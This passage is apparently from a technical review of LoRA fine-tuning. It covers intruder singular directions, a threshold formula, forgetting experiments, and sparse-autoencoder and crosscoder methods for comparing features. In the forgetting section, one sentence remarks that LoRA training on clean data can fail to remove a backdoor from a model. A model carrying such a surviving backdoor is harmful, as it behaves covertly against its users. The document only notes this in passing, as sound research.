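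The critical strength of an adapter in a given layer is then

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

Here γ is the scaling factor α/r, and σ₁(BA) is the top singular value of the product BA, so γσ₁(BA) is the strength of the update's strongest channel. One would have to multiply the update by s* for an intruder to appear. If θ̄ is 3 and the strongest channel has a strength of 2, then s* = 1.5 and the adapter should have no intruder at its normal strength. If s* is below 1, an intruder should appear at that strength. One can compute θ̄ before fine-tuning, but s* also requires the trained adapter.

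The formula has no parameters fitted to data, but it does require choosing z₀. The average φ grows without limit as z approaches σ₁, so z₀ has to be slightly above σ₁. Xie and Alanwar varied z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁, which typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their models and by 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two.

### How well the formula predicts intruders

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models. They multiplied the update to each matrix by 25 different factors and recorded the first factor at which one of the ten strongest directions became an intruder, with ε = 0.5. This gave 9,840 layer scans. Nearly two thirds came from OLMoE, which has 64 separate MLPs in each layer. The main results average over adapters, so OLMoE does not dominate them.

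The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. For classifying layers by whether they had an intruder at normal strength, the mean AUROC was 0.89 across the 14 adapters that had layers of both kinds. Xie and Alanwar compared the formula with two simpler predictors:

| Predictor | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation with measured thresholds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
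| The formula | 82% | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| The adapter's median measured threshold, for every layer | 83% | none | 0.5 |
| The formula with σ₁ of W in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 | – |

The 82% is weak evidence for the formula, since predicting the same value for every layer of an adapter does just as well. That constant has to come from the measurements themselves, and it can't distinguish one layer from another. But the predictor based on σ₁ can, and it ranks the layers slightly better than the formula does. Xie and Alanwar give no AUROC for the σ₁ predictor, so the AUROC of 0.89 doesn't show that the more complicated threshold is needed.

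The formula works much better with a different z₀. Some matrices have a few singular values far above the rest, and placing z₀ just above the remaining ones raises the mean rank correlation to 0.90. Taking the geometric mean of the two versions puts 98% of predictions within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after looking at their own adapters, but on six adapters that other people had trained and published, 99.7% of its predictions were within a factor of two.

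Real intruders usually appear at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Trained updates do not point in random directions relative to W, and an adapter has several channels, any of which may cross the threshold first. Correcting for both removes most of the gap.

### Strength is not enough

Xie and Alanwar also constructed artificial updates for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. Each update's total size was twice its matrix's threshold, but the updates differed in the number and direction of their channels.

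| Artificial update | Result |
|---|---|
| One channel in random directions | An intruder in every matrix, typically at half strength, as predicted |
| Sixteen channels in random directions | Intruders, but only at about three times that strength |
| One channel along W's strongest directions | No intruder at any strength |
| Several channels along W's strongest directions | No intruder at any strength |
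| One channel along weaker directions of W | A new top singular value at about half strength, but no intruder |

With sixteen equal channels, each has a quarter of the total strength, so one would expect intruders to appear at four times the total strength needed with a single channel. They appeared at somewhat less than that because any of the sixteen could produce the first one.

A direction that was weak in W can become one of the strongest in the fine-tuned matrix without being new, because it still matches an original singular vector. An adapter that only strengthens existing directions can therefore change a model considerably without creating an intruder, so the boost LoRA gave to weak directions in GPT-3 did not necessarily produce intruders.

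### Differences between models

LoRA does not always produce intruders, even at a high rank. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters for several models with the same settings. At normal strength, the share of layers with intruders was 0% in OLMo-2-7B, between 8% and 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% in Mistral-7B. The share was 45% in Mamba-2.8B, which has no attention, so intruders are not specific to transformers.

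The task made less difference than the model. Rank-256 adapters for code, chat and summarisation had intruders in 61% to 79% of Mistral's matrices, but only 4% or 5% of Qwen's. The learning rate had a large effect in Mistral:

| Learning rate (Mistral-7B, rank 256, maths) | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

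Lowering the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0001 removed most of the intruders, with no sign that the adapter got worse at its task. It solved 68.8% of GSM8K problems at the lower rate and 64.6% at the higher one, though with 500 test problems that difference could be chance.

The scaling convention can matter just as much. For a rank-64 adapter with α = 128, the usual factor α/r is 2, while α/√r is 16. Switching to α/√r raised the share of matrices with intruders in Qwen2.5-7B from 1% to 66%. DoRA, which trains magnitudes separately, had about the same share as plain LoRA in both Qwen and Mistral.

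The training method affects how an update's strength is divided among its channels. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on maths problems for eight Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning concentrated the update in fewer channels as training went on, at every learning rate they tried. Supervised training did so only at low and high rates, while at moderate rates the update became more evenly spread across the channels.

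To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed one method into the other step by step. The difference appeared when they subtracted the average reward for all answers to a problem from each answer's reward, a common practice in reinforcement learning. For a given total size, a concentrated update has a stronger top channel, so it is closer to the threshold. However, reinforcement learning usually uses lower learning rates, so its updates may still be too small to cross it.

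### Why full fine-tuning rarely produces intruders

Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as their adapters. The updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest channel outside W's own leading directions had a median strength of only 0.005 of the threshold in Qwen and 0.008 in Llama. Intruders appeared in 0.5% of Qwen's layers and none of Llama's.

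They attribute the contrast with LoRA to this spreading, as in the random-matrix example, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The total size of an update spread over N directions is at most √N times the strength of its strongest one. Concentrating a typical Qwen update in a single direction would therefore give a strength of at most about √385 × 0.005 ≈ 0.1 of the threshold, or about 0.15 for Llama. Unless most of the change lay along W's leading directions, which the measurement leaves out, these updates were too small to produce an intruder however they were arranged. They may have been small because full fine-tuning used a lower learning rate. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the best rate for full fine-tuning was about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA.

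The contrast also has exceptions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code, they found similar numbers of intruders throughout the matrices with LoRA and full fine-tuning. They suggest that the large shift from ordinary text to code explains this. Cadenhead and colleagues found that full fine-tuning produced some of the lowest intruder counts of any method they tested in RoBERTa-base, but some of the highest in ViT-Base, an image classifier. LoRA can also leave no intruders, as in OLMo-2, so counting intruders cannot reliably show which method produced a checkpoint.

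## Do the new directions damage what the model knew?

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even though it is more prone to adding intruder dimensions. But Shuttleworth and colleagues concluded that these dimensions cause the forgetting that does occur with LoRA, and that LoRA can cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning when a model learns several tasks in a row.

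### How much models forget

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama-2-7B by its average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where lower accuracy means more forgetting. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, and ARC-Challenge tests school science.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 61.7% (rank 256) | 54.5% |
| Programming questions and answers | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
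| Mathematical web pages | 61.6% (rank 256) | 61.3% |
| Maths questions and answers | 56.7% (rank 256) | 55.9% |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but only slightly less when trained on maths. It forgot less partly because it learned less, since higher ranks both learned more and forgot more. But on the programming questions, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less. On maths, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Forgetting less is a drawback when the aim is to remove something from the model. For example, training on clean data with LoRA can fail to remove a backdoor.

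Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in their RoBERTa models as the increase in loss (average prediction error) on a sample of pretraining text. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models had nearly equal accuracy on the new tasks, but LoRA forgot less on all six when α was 2r. With α fixed at 8, high-rank adapters reached similar accuracy but forgot much more, and at high learning rates a rank-8 adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

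Models that forgot more tended to have more intruders. The rank correlation between forgetting and the number of intruders was 0.97 in the RoBERTa learning-rate experiment and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. The number of intruders was not significantly related to task accuracy. These correlations alone do not show that intruders cause forgetting, because higher learning rates and longer training could increase both.

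### Shrinking the intruders

To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues edited the fine-tuned weights directly. In each matrix that had an intruder, they took the strongest one, with output direction u, input direction v and singular value σ. They then replaced the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW with

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, 0.7 weakens the intruder by 30%, and 0 removes it. The researchers then remeasured the model's accuracy on the new task and its loss on pretraining text, without training it further. The table gives some of the results as percentage changes from the unedited fine-tuned model.

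| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.1 | −3.3% | −52.0% |
| RoBERTa, logical entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | 0.5 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

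Across the twelve adapters tested, mild shrinking (λ = 0.7) reduced forgetting by 4% to 33% and changed task accuracy only slightly, by between −2.7% and +1.3%. Stronger shrinking sometimes seriously damaged the new skill, so intruders can support that skill as well as cause forgetting.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an ordinary singular vector in the RoBERTa models that was about as strong as the intruder. Forgetting increased sharply, and task accuracy fell more than when they shrank the intruder, so weakening just any strong direction does not reduce forgetting. When they made the intruders 50% stronger, forgetting rose considerably while task accuracy stayed about the same.

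However, the control does not compare intruders with the rest of the LoRA update. An intruder consists largely of the adapter's strongest channel, so shrinking it partly undoes the fine-tuning. Shrinking the whole update might work just as well, and in a rank-1 adapter the two edits are nearly the same. Much of the forgetting also remained after the edit, although each matrix could contain other intruders that the edit did not shrink.

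### Learning several tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. They then tested the model on all six tasks, retraining only the final layer that outputs the answer.

LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As the models trained on more tasks, LoRA models of every rank lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks lost the most. Each new task added new intruder dimensions to the merged LoRA weights, whereas full fine-tuning largely preserved the original singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them. However, the low-rank models also used higher learning rates, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the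 accumulated intruder dimensions.

Pandey (2026) reports the opposite result in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. When BERT-base learned four language tasks in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA. Full fine-tuning still gave higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

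The LoRA model had learned little that it could forget. Adding the lost accuracy back gives the average accuracy just after training on each task, which was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four datasets. In another test, training only the final layer caused 3.1 points of forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6. Pandey concludes that LoRA helps mainly by leaving nearly all the weights frozen, but the low learning rate probably also contributed. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, while Shuttleworth and colleagues used 0.00015 for their rank-8 adapters.

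### Strengthening the update until the model breaks

To test the link between intruders and forgetting, Xie and Alanwar strengthened adapters by multiplying each one's whole update by a factor s. They then measured the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

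The threshold in the table is the factor at which an intruder appeared in the median matrix.

| Adapter | Threshold | Perplexity at s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Mistral-7B, maths, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | – |

Xie and Alanwar defined the onset of damage as the first factor at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times that of the base model. Across 16 adapters, the rank correlation between this onset and the median threshold was 0.86. Damage typically began at 1.4 times the threshold, and this ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.3.

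These thresholds were measured in the trained adapters, so their correlation does not test whether the formula can predict damage in advance. The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. A larger update needs a smaller multiplier both to create intruders and to disrupt the model, so the two thresholds could be correlated even if intruders did no special harm.

In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the update either only in the matrices past their predicted threshold or only in the others, keeping the total size of the change the same. In the rank-256 Mistral adapter, strengthening the update in the matrices past the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening it in the others raised perplexity to 39. From this comparison, they state that matrices past the threshold account for up to 240 times more forgetting.

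That figure exaggerates the contrast because it is a ratio of perplexities, which grow exponentially with the loss. The loss rose by about 7.6 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, a ratio of 3.6. The groups were also very uneven, with 221 of the adapter's 224 matrices past the threshold. Outside Mistral, crossing the threshold made a change only moderately more harmful. In Qwen, where the split was 143 to 53, perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69, a ratio of about 1.6, and the ratio in Llama was about 1.5. Xie and Alanwar consider these ratios conservative, since matching the total size pushed some matrices in the second group past their own thresholds.

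### Keeping the update below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar turned their formula into a training rule. It caps α separately for each matrix so that the update's strongest channel should end training at 70% of the threshold. The rule needs one constant from an earlier training run to estimate how strong the channel will become. In the Mistral adapter, it reduced the rise in perplexity by 62%:

| Training of the Mistral adapter | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
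|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| α reduced using the thresholds | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| Learning rate halved | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The base model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag, so the rule recovered about half of the loss. Reducing α in every matrix by the rule's average reduction worked equally well within the margin of error, and halving the learning rate worked at least as well. The gain seems to come from a weaker update overall, and the separate limits for each matrix add little.

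The thresholds may still help to identify which models need a weaker update. Fine-tuning Qwen raised perplexity by only 0.35 with the usual settings and by 0.34 with the rule. When Xie and Alanwar instead strengthened Qwen's weaker updates towards the thresholds, perplexity rose by 0.99.

### Rank and the similarity of tasks

Some researchers explain forgetting without giving intruders a special role. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* describes a training penalty that spreads an update's strength more evenly across its channels. In a small Qwen model trained on maths, translation and instructions in Hausa, the penalty reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.6 to about 14.6 and also improved the fit to the training data. Yet directions with no close original match held about the same share of the fine-tuned matrices' total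 strength with the penalty (97%) as without it (96%).

This shows that new directions can come with different amounts of forgetting, but strong intruders could still do harm. The 97% figure covers directions of every strength, and "new" here means a cosine below 0.9. The penalty may have removed intruders as Shuttleworth and colleagues more strictly define them, because spreading the update evenly weakens its strongest channel. A different method that limits the update's size achieved much of the same benefit, so it is hard to tell the effect of an even spread from the effect of a smaller update.

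In the same model, raising the rank of ordinary LoRA from 4 to 512 increased Wikipedia perplexity from 13.6 to 15.5 while improving the fit to the new data. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar pattern for a simplified network that learns two tasks. Raising the rank helps with the second task only until the rank matches the number of dimensions that task needs, but forgetting of the first task keeps growing beyond that point.

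*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) instead found nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when the tasks used nearly perpendicular directions. The gradients in these experiments had an effective rank of about 1, whatever the adapter's nominal rank. On real benchmarks, forgetting was only approximately independent of rank. The two findings are compatible if a higher rank increases forgetting only when training uses the extra directions.

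Forgetting may also depend on how similar the old material is to the new. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and tested it on 57 subjects. Rank had the largest effect on forgetting. At low capacity the model forgot roughly the same amount in every subject, while at higher capacity the amount depended on how close the subject was to medicine.

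### Methods that avoid intruders or limit forgetting

One way to avoid intruders is to restrict training to the directions already in W. VeFA, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains only a scaling factor for each input of a matrix. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the new weights are

W(I + Λ).

Every column of the new matrix is a multiple of a column of W, so the update's outputs stay within the space spanned by W's columns. This rules out intruders under Wang and colleagues' definition, but not under the cosine definition. For example, greatly enlarging one column could create a strong output direction that mixes many of the original ones.

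Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on seven image datasets in turn. After training on 16 examples per class, LoRA reduced accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 1.1 to 14.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset. With VeFA, the change ranged from a 2.3-point loss to a 2.0-point gain, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded LoRA's on six of the seven datasets. VeFA did slightly worse on language tasks, where RoBERTa-base averaged 85.2 with VeFA and 86.7 with LoRA. Projecting LoRA's updates onto the main output directions of W also often recovered some of the performance lost on other tasks. But projection also shrinks the updates, so removing the new directions may not be the only reason for the recovery.

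More restrictive methods can prevent the model from learning enough. In the small Qwen model, VeRA, TinyLoRA and SVF (which trains only the singular values of W) kept Wikipedia perplexity between 13.0 and 13.2, but perplexity on the training data stayed between 9.7 and 11.5, compared with 4.8 for ordinary LoRA.

Another approach allows new directions but penalises changes that would harm old skills. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, use the penalty

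λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is a trained number in A or B, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive performance on the old material is to that number. In this formula λ sets the strength of the penalty. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on GSM8K, it raised average accuracy on the three common-sense and science benchmarks from 60.9% to 64.9%, while GSM8K accuracy changed from 24.8% to 24.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. A penalty that treated all the numbers alike preserved slightly more (65.7%) but cut GSM8K accuracy to 18.4%.

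Sliwa and colleagues estimated sensitivity with data from the same three benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, which may make the method look better than it is. When they used data from only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge, the method still reduced forgetting on all three, including the two whose data they had not used.

Mixing old material into the new training data, called replay, can also reduce forgetting. Narula and colleagues report that replaying 100 real examples reduced their forgetting score from 0.352 to 0.142. Replaying 100 "endogenous" examples, apparently written by the model itself, reduced it to 0.070, and accuracy on the medical questions was 78.5%, compared with 78.0% without replay.

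## Does the update reuse existing features or build new ones?

An intruder dimension is new to a weight matrix, but it doesn't necessarily add a new feature to the model. Suppose a rank-one update σuvᵀ has an input direction v that already represented medical questions and an output direction u that already made answers sound confident. The update connects these two existing features, so medical questions now lead to confident answers. It can still count as an intruder because a feature's direction may be a mixture of many original singular vectors.

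A new feature can also appear without an intruder. Suppose a hidden unit in an MLP outputs max(0, 0.7a + 0.7b − 1.5), where a is 1 if one concept is present in the text and 0 if it is not, and b is the same for a second concept. The unit never activates, because 0.7a + 0.7b is at most 1.4. If fine-tuning raises both weights to 1, the unit outputs 0.5 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. The model can now detect the combination, although the update only strengthened a direction that was already in the weights.

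Counting intruders therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning built new features. Researchers have to look at the activations instead.

### Listing a model's features

The usual tool for listing features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector h from a few of them:

z = max(0, W_enc(h − b) + c), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b.

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z gives its strength for the current token. Training reduces the error between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of z at zero. The dictionary usually has several times more directions than h has dimensions, because models seem to represent extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Researchers interpret an entry by looking for a common theme in the passages that activate it most strongly.

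Training a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B. On average, 58.1% of the entries in one dictionary had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, excluding the third or so of entries that were almost never active.

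The entries that matter most to predictions can be the least stable across dictionaries. In five other models, the 50 entries whose removal most damaged predictions had a counterpart in another dictionary only 5% to 11% of the time. A single direction carries most of the variance in those models, and each dictionary splits it up differently. An entry may therefore lack a match because of chance in dictionary training, even when the underlying model is the same.

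### Comparing two models with one dictionary

A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. Each entry has a single strength for a given token but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the standard way to score an entry, which compares the lengths of its two directions. For a fine-tuned model and its base, the score is

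R = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

If the lengths are 1.8 and 0.2, R is 0.9 and the entry belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model. An R near 0.5 means both models use the entry. R doesn't depend on where the directions point, so two perpendicular directions of equal length also give 0.5.

Crosscoders are biased towards shared entries because a shared entry reduces the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some entries for each model. They tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The method found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

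Entries that look exclusive to one model can also be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research on how networks store features, reports that in one comparison these entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. An exclusive entry helps to rebuild only one model's activations, so it has to be active more often to be worth including in the dictionary. A simulation reproduced the difference in frequency with 700 known factors and 1,024 entries, but not with 450 factors and 4,096 entries.

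The choice of text also affects the comparison, because a feature that the base model has but rarely activates on that text will look exclusive to a fine-tuned model that activates it often.

### Evidence for reuse

Many researchers believe that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites two observations behind this view: about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into a reliable assistant, and fine-tuning mostly changes the model's predictions of stylistic words.

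*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Largely the same components did this in roughly the same way before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did it better. Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Abilities that seemed lost came back after a little further training. Neither result rules out that fine-tuning builds new features when the training data requires something the base model cannot do at all.

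The rank-one reasoning adapter of Ward and colleagues is easier to inspect directly than a higher-rank update. Each of its 448 parts has a single input direction, so a part's activity at each token is one number, Ax. At higher ranks, the individual rows of A have no fixed meaning, and the SVD always gives perpendicular directions, though features need not be perpendicular.

Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages on which each part of the adapter was most active. A language model then described what the passages had in common and judged whether the description fitted all of them. It rated 22% of the parts as having one clear meaning, about the same share as among ordinary MLP neurons in the base model. One part responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. The adapter's parts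 responded more often than the neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and the language of reasoning.

Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. About 2,000 of its entries were in use. Of these, 62% had one clear meaning and another 22% were broad but consistent. Much of the information was therefore in combinations of parts. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) argue that a rank-one direction must mix several meanings because it has to carry the whole change by itself.

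These results are consistent with reuse, since the base model must already have represented things like the word "Wait" and mathematical variables. But they cover only what activates each part. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding the adapter's directions to its activations, but the results were inconclusive. The effects were noticeable only above 50 times the normal strength, when the model kept writing "Wait" and revising its work. The study did not compare the adapter's directions with a dictionary of the base model's features, so some of them could be new.

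### Does the Gemma-2-9B study show new features?

Fine-tuning can create features in principle. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a feature missing from its pretraining while keeping the old ones. The number of examples required grows only linearly with the input dimension. The proof does not cover transformers or show how often fine-tuning creates features in practice.

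*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports what looks like strong evidence that LoRA does this in a large model. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. He or she then recorded the activation difference at six layers and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each adapter and layer. This produced 24 dictionaries, each with 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions, which were compared with dictionaries of the same size from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the base model.

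For each adapter direction, the study took the highest cosine similarity with any direction in the base dictionary. These maxima averaged about 0.071, and more than 99% were below 0.3. Prasanth K concludes that the adapters' features are geometrically separate from the base model's and that tools made for the base model could miss them.

However, random directions would give nearly the same result. Prasanth K uses zero as the value expected by chance, which is correct for the cosine of one random pair, but the study takes the largest of 16,384 cosines. For random directions, each cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√3584 ≈ 0.0167. The median of the largest is the value that a single cosine exceeds with probability (ln 2)/16,384, or about 1 in 23,600. For a normal distribution, this is 3.93 standard deviations, so the median is 3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066, and the mean is about the same. A common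 shortcut, √(2 ln 16,384 / 3584), gives 0.074, which is slightly too high.

The study also compared the spaces spanned by the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary. The first principal angle between two such spaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest remaining among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Delisle and Tan give the average squared cosine of these angles for random spaces as the larger number of dimensions divided by the total. Here that is 256/3584 = 1/14, which corresponds to an angle of 74.5°. Averaging the angles themselves gives about 76.6°.

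| Measurement | Adapter and base dictionaries | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.0655–0.0671 | 0.0656 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Best cosines below 0.3 | 99.4–99.8% | 100% |
| Mean principal angle | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

The typical adapter direction is no closer to the base dictionary than a random one. The small departures from chance are all towards the base model's features. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the directions (about 40 to 100 per dictionary) had a cosine above 0.3, which would almost never happen by chance. The lack of angles below 20° is not evidence of separation, since random spaces of this size would have almost none below 59°.

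Prasanth K also reports that the average angle varied by at most about 2° across direction counts from 64 to 512. For random 64-dimensional spaces, the average would be about 83.5°. The strongest adapter directions therefore overlap with the strongest base directions considerably more than random directions would.

### Unused entries and unfamiliar data

Unused entries could explain why most of the directions look random. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an entry that never becomes active receives no gradient and keeps its random starting direction. The study does not report how many of the 16,384 entries ever became active. If most never did, the median cosine and the share below 0.3 would mainly reflect the autoencoder's random initialization.

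Prasanth K acknowledges that the study did not compare two dictionaries for the base model. Delisle and Tan's match rate of 58.1% is a partial substitute. At the same cosine threshold of 0.7, only 0.01% to 0.02% of the adapter entries had a match, or two or three per dictionary. Changing the seed alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But Delisle and Tan counted only entries in use and trained both dictionaries on the same activations, while Prasanth K counted every entry and compared a dictionary trained on differences with one trained on full activations. A fairer test would count only entries in use and also compare two dictionaries trained on the same adapter's differences.

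Gemma Scope rebuilt the activation differences very poorly, which is another argument for new features. Its error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the length of the difference, so an output of all zeros, with an error of exactly 1, would have been better. The autoencoders trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on new text.

Gemma Scope would fail this test even if the adapter had only strengthened or weakened existing features. If a feature falls from a strength of 12 to 10, the difference is −2 along its direction, which z cannot represent because its entries cannot be negative. If the feature instead rises from 10 to 12, the difference of 2 may be too small to activate the entry. The autoencoder also adds its constant b, which is suited to full activations but not to differences.

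### What an activation difference contains

Prasanth K treats the activation difference as the adapter's direct contribution, BAx. This would be true of the output of a single adapted matrix with an unchanged input, but the study measured the residual stream after many layers. Let f be what a layer adds to the stream in the base model, and f′ what it adds with the adapter. If earlier layers have changed the layer's input from h to h + δ, the difference after the layer is

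δ + [f′(h + δ) − f(h + δ)] + [f(h + δ) − f(h)].

Here δ is the change in the layer's input caused by earlier layers, f′(h + δ) − f(h + δ) is the effect of the layer's own adapter, and f(h + δ) − f(h) is how much the frozen layer's output changes when its input changes by δ. The adapter's effect is generally not BAx, because its query, key and value updates reach the residual stream only through the frozen parts of attention.

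The average length of the difference in the rank-4 model grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. Some of this growth must come from the base model's own layers passing on and transforming earlier changes. The study also measured how similarly the base activations and the differences arrange the same tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. This similarity rose from between 0.05 and 0.08 at layer 18 to between 0.67 and 0.69 at layer 38, where the differences largely follow what the base model already represented.

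The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, which Prasanth K calls the study's main limitation. There is therefore no evidence linking the directions to a learned behaviour. The study shows that a base dictionary describes activation differences poorly, but not that LoRA created new features.

### Using the base dictionary on both models

It is better to apply a base dictionary to the full activations of both models and compare the resulting feature strengths. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this for the instruction-following model Gemma 3 1B after full fine-tuning on logic, maths, refusing harmful requests or using software tools.

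The activations barely seemed to change. Even at layer 22, where they changed most, their cosine similarity to the original activations was at least 0.96. The dictionary strengths changed far more. After training on logic, their cosine similarity to the original strengths at that layer was 0.557.

These results are less contradictory than they look. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.96 leaves a difference of √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28 times that length. A change of this size can push many entries across the thresholds at which they become active. A random change of the same size would also have some of this effect, so the drop in cosine alone does not show which features the training targeted.

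The changes still had much more structure than random noise. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of their variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, some directions disturbed unusually many entries, and the strongest of these accounted for 17% to 33% of the variance. These changes came from full fine-tuning, so a few dominant directions in the activations do not imply a low-rank update.

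Chopra's measurement shows that fine-tuning can greatly change how a model uses existing features, including some with no obvious connection to the task. The measurement cannot identify new features, because with a fixed base dictionary a new feature appears only as a mixture of old ones or as reconstruction error.

### Testing a new direction in the base model

If fine-tuning reuses features the base model already had, adding a direction found in the fine-tuned model to the base model's activations may produce the new behaviour there too. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models trained on narrow tasks.

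Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow training, because these contribute little to the total reconstruction error. Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a separate penalty for failing to predict the activation difference Δ:

‖Δ − (W_tuned − W_base)z_Δ‖².

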